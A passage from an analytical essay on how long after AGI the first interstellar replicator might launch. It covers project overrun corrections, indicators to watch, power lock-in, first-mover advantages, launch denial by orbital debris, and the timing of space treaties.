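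Large projects on the ground run late too. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports that nine in ten projects of a billion dollars or more go over budget, with no improvement in 70 years of data. Dams take 45% longer than planned on average. Budget allowances for surprises also tend to be too small. The company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10% was reasonable, and construction went 80% over budget. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5% of the more than 16,000 projects in Flyvbjerg's later database missed their budget, their schedule or both.

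This evidence justifies adding about 45% to the time for testing and for building the launcher, but not to the other steps, because the growth rates come from measured data and a century of human research already includes the usual delays. With the correction, the middle case launches in year 30 instead of 26. When the forecast also includes a one-in-four chance of never launching and a possible halt, the correction moves the median from year 51 to about year 57. AGI might plan better than people do. Flyvbjerg blames overruns partly on turnover among managers and on promoters who gain from low estimates, and AGI could fix the first more easily than the second. He also blames unfamiliar technology, and a replicator would be less familiar than any dam.

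The ranges need a larger correction than the median. If people's 80% ranges contain the answer only about half the time, the range from year 6 to year 102 should run from about year 2 to nearly year 400. Two years would leave hardly any time to build a launcher, so most of the widening should be at the late end.

### Signs to watch

Some evidence will arrive before AGI. Robotic arms are a better guide than humanoids because factories buy them to do useful work. Their production doubles only about every eight years, according to Denain and Rivière. In past emergencies, such as the Second World War, sudden demand raised yearly growth multiples by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. A similar surge could shorten the doubling time for arms to 10 to 16 months.

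High-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, are the part most likely to run short. Current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière expect it to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. They assume that people run the factories and robots don't help to build robots, so production above their range would suggest that robots had started helping.

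The thresholds below are judgements, apart from the robot numbers, which are Denain and Rivière's range for a surge that lasts three years.

| Sign | Shorten the estimate if | Lengthen it if |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid production three years after robots can do most manual work | It passes 15 million a year | It is below 1.5 million a year |
| Time to build a new factory (now 6–9 months at best in China, two years or more in the West) | Robots do it in under three months | It stays above a year |
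| World energy supply after full automation | It doubles in under four years | It takes more than seven |
| Manufacturing on the Moon or an asteroid | A factory copies itself and imports less than 1% of the copy's mass | It still imports motors and chips after ten years |
| Research on physical machines | Most first prototypes work | Designs pile up while they wait for tests |
| Launch lasers | Engineers make thousands act as one | They can't get past hundreds |
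| Politics and money | Someone pays for a launcher | The main powers agree on a limit and check each other |

Closed-loop manufacturing in space, where a factory makes nearly all its own parts from local material, deserves the most attention because it affects both the launch and the swarm. If it worked within five years of AGI, that would rule out the slow research case, which causes the largest delay to the launch in the sensitivity table. The middle estimate for the launch would hardly change, because the launcher would still not be ready.

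Energy growth is easier to measure but takes longer to judge. Even on Binder's path, the first doubling takes about four years, so one slow year proves little. Binder calls a few years of delay in adopting robots a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is fair when forecasting a calendar date, but the same few years could be a tenth or more of an interval that starts at AGI.

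## What the interval means for lock-in and first movers

The first replicator leaves 6 years after AGI in the fast case, 26 in the middle case and 102 in the slow case. In the fast case, the people who run the leading governments and AI companies when AGI arrives could still be in charge at the launch. If senders keep the stars they reach, those people would divide up nearly all the material and energy that humanity will ever have. The middle and slow cases leave far more time for power to change hands, since the United States holds six or seven presidential elections in 26 years and about 25 in a century.

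In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. One of those reasons is space settlement, which he thinks could become possible surprisingly soon after AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

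### Why the first division might last

Lock-in occurs when some feature of civilization, such as who holds power, becomes very hard to change. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, defines it in terms of uncertainty. A feature is locked in once the range of forms it could take in the long run becomes much smaller. Under this definition, a locked-in world can still change. If the US rather than China came to dominate after AGI, the US government might change many times, but some futures would already be very unlikely.

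Past rulers lost control because they died, because their successors wanted something else, or because rivals defeated them. MacAskill expects AGI to weaken all three causes. Drawing on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, he describes a government that trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and gives it authority over police and military robots. The government stores copies in several places and periodically reloads the original to check whether the working versions have drifted from its goals. Much longer lives, or digital copies of a ruler, could have a similar effect.

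A long interval would then offer less protection than the number of elections suggests. A government that secured its power for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If that happened soon after AGI, the same rulers might still decide who may launch in year 102.

Whether senders could keep their stars depends on how easily they could defend them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that defenders have the advantage, because attackers must cross light years and a cloud of dust around a star would destroy almost anything that arrived at close to light speed. But MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard analysis of the question. Stone guesses that an attacker would need about five times as much energy as a defender, and possibly 20 times as much. He thinks this applies only once the defender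 has a simple Dyson swarm, perhaps 20 years after arriving. Before that, he expects fights between spacecraft to favour the attacker. A sender that reached a star five years before a rival might therefore lose it, unless its replicator built a swarm much faster than Stone assumes.

If defenders have a large advantage, how stars are first allocated matters a great deal. A finders-keepers rule favours whoever has the most launchers at the time, and an auction favours whoever is richest. MacAskill adds that a carefully designed procedure could also lock in a mistake. Owners could trade stars later, but what they could get would depend on what they started with.

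Even a very stable arrangement can end, as *Until the Stars Burn Out* points out. If it has the same chance k of ending each year, it lasts on average:

expected years = 1/k − 1

If a regime's chance of collapsing each year, k, is one in a million, it lasts 999,999 years on average. The essay's rough guesses for k run from one in 100,000 to one in a trillion. At one in 100,000, a regime has only a 22% chance of lasting the 150,000 years that a probe at half light speed needs to reach the far side of the galaxy. For a regime to last billions of years, k has to be below about one in a billion, and nobody has evidence that any institution could be that stable. Ownership spread over many independent stars might outlast any single government, since a collapse at one star need not affect the others.

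### What a head start is worth

If two rivals grow at the same steady rate and one starts earlier, the leader stays ahead by a constant factor:

leader's size / rival's size = 2^(lead / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Five-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 32 |
| 8 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 181 |
| 1 month | 64 | 4,096 | 10^18 |

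A one-year lead hardly matters at today's growth rates. It would give the leader 2.8 times its rival's industrial capacity at the pace of Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury plan, and about 4,000 times if industry doubles every month. The table's last entry, for a five-year lead with monthly doublings, is impossible because going from present energy use to the Sun's whole output takes only 44 doublings. The leader would reach that limit before the rival began.

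Whether a lead lasts once growth reaches its limit depends on whether the rivals draw on the same resources. If two rivals take sunlight from a shared supply as they grow, until none is left, one with a one-year lead ends up with about 74% of it if both double every eight months, and more than 99.9% if both double every month. If each rival instead has its own territory that the other can't touch, the second fills its territory a year later and the lead disappears. The first mover therefore gains a lasting advantage only by taking something the rival could have used.

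The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If growth accelerates, the same lead becomes more valuable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy example in which output follows e^(t²). A group that is one unit of time ahead has about 20 times its rival's output when the rival is at t = 1, and about 150 times when the rival is at t = 2.

Imitation and trade counteract the leader's advantage by helping the rival grow faster than it could alone. Force can end the race, and even a leader with 2.8 times its rival's industry may not be safe from attack. A rival that expects the gap to widen has a reason to attack early, or to bargain while it still has something to offer.

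### One country outgrowing the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson considers how a country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. He expects growth to accelerate after AGI, and his illustration uses the equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is starting output, k is a constant and t is the time in years. In this model, larger economies grow faster. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and initially grows at 5% a year, while everyone else together starts with 40 and initially grows at 3.3%. The leader's output is twice that of the rest combined after 10 years, three times after 15 and 11 times after 19. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 20, so real growth would have to slow before then.

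Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the comparison should be between trading blocs. The US produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world could outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs to start with more than half of world output. He thinks the US could plausibly reach that share because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of one quarter can't rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US would have a little over 70%. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

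Cutting off trade would damage a country's economy, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but faster growth would let it recover much sooner. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its previous level. Recovery would take 19 months if output then doubled every year, but only seven weeks if it doubled every month.

He finds imitation a more convincing objection. Laggards can copy what the leader had to discover, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US. American AI companies would profit from telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AIs did the sensitive research, because no humans would know the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head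 start of years, or maybe months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. Secrecy may protect software this way, but buyers could still learn how a robot works by taking it apart.

Allies might also hesitate because some of their partners could later outgrow them. If 51 people out of 100 join forces and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop its citizens from splitting off. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

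A single company is less likely to outgrow the rest of the world, though Davidson finds the idea surprisingly plausible. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. A company that started with $1 trillion would exceed that after nine doublings, which would take nine months at one doubling a month. At one doubling a year, which is closer to his estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would have to keep a monopoly on the best AI for about nine years while everyone else's capital did not grow.

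In this argument, space matters mainly because it could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country reached 90% of world output and then ran out of new technology to discover, others would eventually catch up, unless it had already taken 90% of the solar system's resources. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of those resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers Russia as a precedent, though the possible gain in space is far larger. Russia expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and it still benefits from that land.

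### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

Stone divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, someone could take control of Earth using AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, someone could take control of the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm. If nobody does that either, several powers compete for the galaxy. Stone's personal judgement is that the first stage determines about 70% of the long-term future, the second 30% and the third hardly any. He gives the third so little weight because he doubts that one power could reach most stars before rivals that also had swarms.

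Stone imagines two rivals around 2040. One immediately sends a replicator to build a swarm at Alpha Centauri, while the other builds a swarm around the Sun. Stone expects the second to win, because it would soon have the energy to launch many faster probes and could interfere with the first rival's launch laser. If the first rival's craft also relied on a laser to brake, the second could block the beam, and the craft would fly past the star.

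Interference would do little against a craft already on its way with its own braking rocket. Stone's point about speed is stronger, but it holds only if early probes are slow. In the middle case, a probe leaves in year 26 at a tenth of light speed, and a 0.1% swarm exists by year 45. If the swarm's owner then launched a probe at half light speed, it would overtake the first one after 2.4 light years and reach Proxima Centauri about 15 years ahead of it. But if the first probe also flew at half light speed, it would arrive about ten years before the swarm existed.

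One reader replied that growth on Earth would probably settle the contest before anyone built a swarm. Earth's 1% heat level allows energy use to grow only 60-fold, but that might be enough. If a country with a quarter of the world's energy multiplied its supply 60-fold while the others didn't grow, it would have 95% of the total. If the others were only a year or two behind, they could catch up while the heat limit held the leader back, and the contest would continue in space.

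A critic objected that rivals with the same technology would start at about the same time, because everyone would know that waiting a year could be fatal. Stone answered that a weaker country could still get ahead by putting far more of its resources into space, especially if it already had mines and factories there.

Secrecy would make a head start more valuable, but four years of it seems unlikely. On Stone's figures, a swarm's collectors multiply about 80-fold in four years, so a rival who noticed a $500 million project four years late would have to spend $40 billion to match it. He suggests that the builder could pose as an asteroid miner or work on the far side of the Sun, but he gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could hide the project, and doubts that it would stay hidden for long. Another critic pointed out that the research alone would take a programme bigger than Apollo,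 which would be very hard to hide. Infrared telescopes could also detect the collectors' heat.

Even if the builder got a head start, it might not last. A latecomer could place collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade the earlier ones. Stone expects this to set off a race inwards until the collectors overheat or melt. The best design might win that race instead of the earliest. He also concedes that a superintelligence on Earth might defeat a swarm run by a less capable AI.

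### Closing off access to space

A first mover could try to trap its rivals on Earth by filling low orbits with debris. Fin Moorhouse investigates this in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). He estimates a rocket's expected number of disabling collisions as:

C = n × σ × v × T

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is its speed relative to the fragments and T is the time it spends among them. The rocket's chance of getting through is e^(−C). A departing rocket crosses the danger zone in about eight minutes, while satellites stay in it for years. C is currently about 5 × 10^−7, or one rocket lost in two million launches.

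Moorhouse thinks a chain reaction of collisions in orbit is more likely than not in the ten years after an industrial explosion if operators keep breaking disposal rules and nobody gets much better at avoiding or removing debris. Even if this made space 500,000 times as dangerous for rockets, 78% of launches would still succeed.

Someone who deliberately spread fine debris could do more harm. If C were 10, it would take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance of getting one rocket through. Shields would help far more than extra launches. If they stopped 99% of otherwise fatal fragments, C would fall to 0.1 and about 90% of launches would succeed. The best shields have a thin outer sheet that shatters a fragment and spreads the impact over the wall behind it. Moorhouse calculates that stopping a two-gram fragment at ten kilometres a second would take about 0.7 centimetres of aluminium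 behind such a sheet, or 4.6 centimetres without one.

The strategy has political problems too. A country that launched debris from Earth would give others time to bomb its launch sites or send up their own craft. A country strong enough to stop them could probably dominate Earth without the debris. A base on the Moon would be harder to attack, but moving loose grains from there into low orbits would take months of repeated passes through the upper atmosphere, and most of the grains would be lost.

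In the discussion of *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, Moorhouse says the subject turned out to be much less important than he had expected, though the world probably still underrates it. He did not study sabotage of launch sites or attacks on rockets in flight, which might block access to space better than debris. Debris could also destroy the satellites that countries use to monitor each other, which would make an agreement to limit interstellar launches harder to enforce.

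### Which rules have to come first

A superintelligence that shared human goals could probably write better rules for settling other stars than anyone can write today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this as a reason to leave many problems until later, but not those where the chance to act disappears before superintelligence can help. One example is treaty negotiation, which AI might not speed up much.

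If negotiations take five to ten years, as estimated earlier, the length of the interval determines when they have to start. The years in the next table count from AGI.

| Rule | Needed before | Latest start, fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may launch to other stars | First interstellar launch | 4 years before AGI to 1 year after | Years 16–21 | Years 92–97 |
| Who may use asteroids, planets and sunlight on a large scale | Industry moves into space | 3 years before AGI to 2 years after | Years 6–11 | Years 31–36 |
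| How rivals will share the gains | It is clear who will win | Before AGI | Before AGI | Before AGI |

If AGI arrives in 2028 and the fast case is right, talks on launches have to begin between 2024 and 2029. In the middle case, negotiators could wait until well after AGI and use its advice. They would have less time to agree on rules for resources within the solar system, because large-scale mining would start about ten years before the first launch.

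In all of the cases, an agreement to share the gains has to come before anyone knows who will lead. At that stage, the US and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such a deal has to bind both sides in advance, which is difficult with today's methods of verification.

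If a temporary limit on launches holds, many other decisions can wait, including which groups should get which stars and what they should build there. Forethought adds that an agreement to leave space resources alone in the near term would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion.

MacAskill describes a common objection that the effects of anything people do now, other than preventing extinction, will fade over long periods. This is a serious worry for space law, because countries can withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty, and a country that had outgrown all the others could ignore it. MacAskill replies that mortality, new technology and conquest have made history so changeable, and that AGI could end much of this. His reply is a reason to expect that whatever rules exist once conditions stabilise will last, but a treaty signed today would first have to survive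 the most turbulent years.

The Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, but so far nobody has had much to gain by breaking it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that many of MacAskill's proposals may well have no effect, but that on average they should help.

A short interval makes early rules more urgent and also more likely to survive until they are needed. If a treaty is in force when AGI arrives and has a 3% chance of collapsing each year after that, it has an 83% chance of lasting until a launch in year 6, 45% until year 26 and 4% until year 102. Someone who expects a long interval should therefore care less about the wording of a treaty now and more about whether later governments will be able to write a good one.

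AGI could also enforce a treaty, if each side could verify that the other's military AIs would obey it. Such a treaty would be much less likely to collapse, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that it could continue even after both sides regretted it. A launch ban enforced this way would also be a form of lock-in, unless it had an end date.
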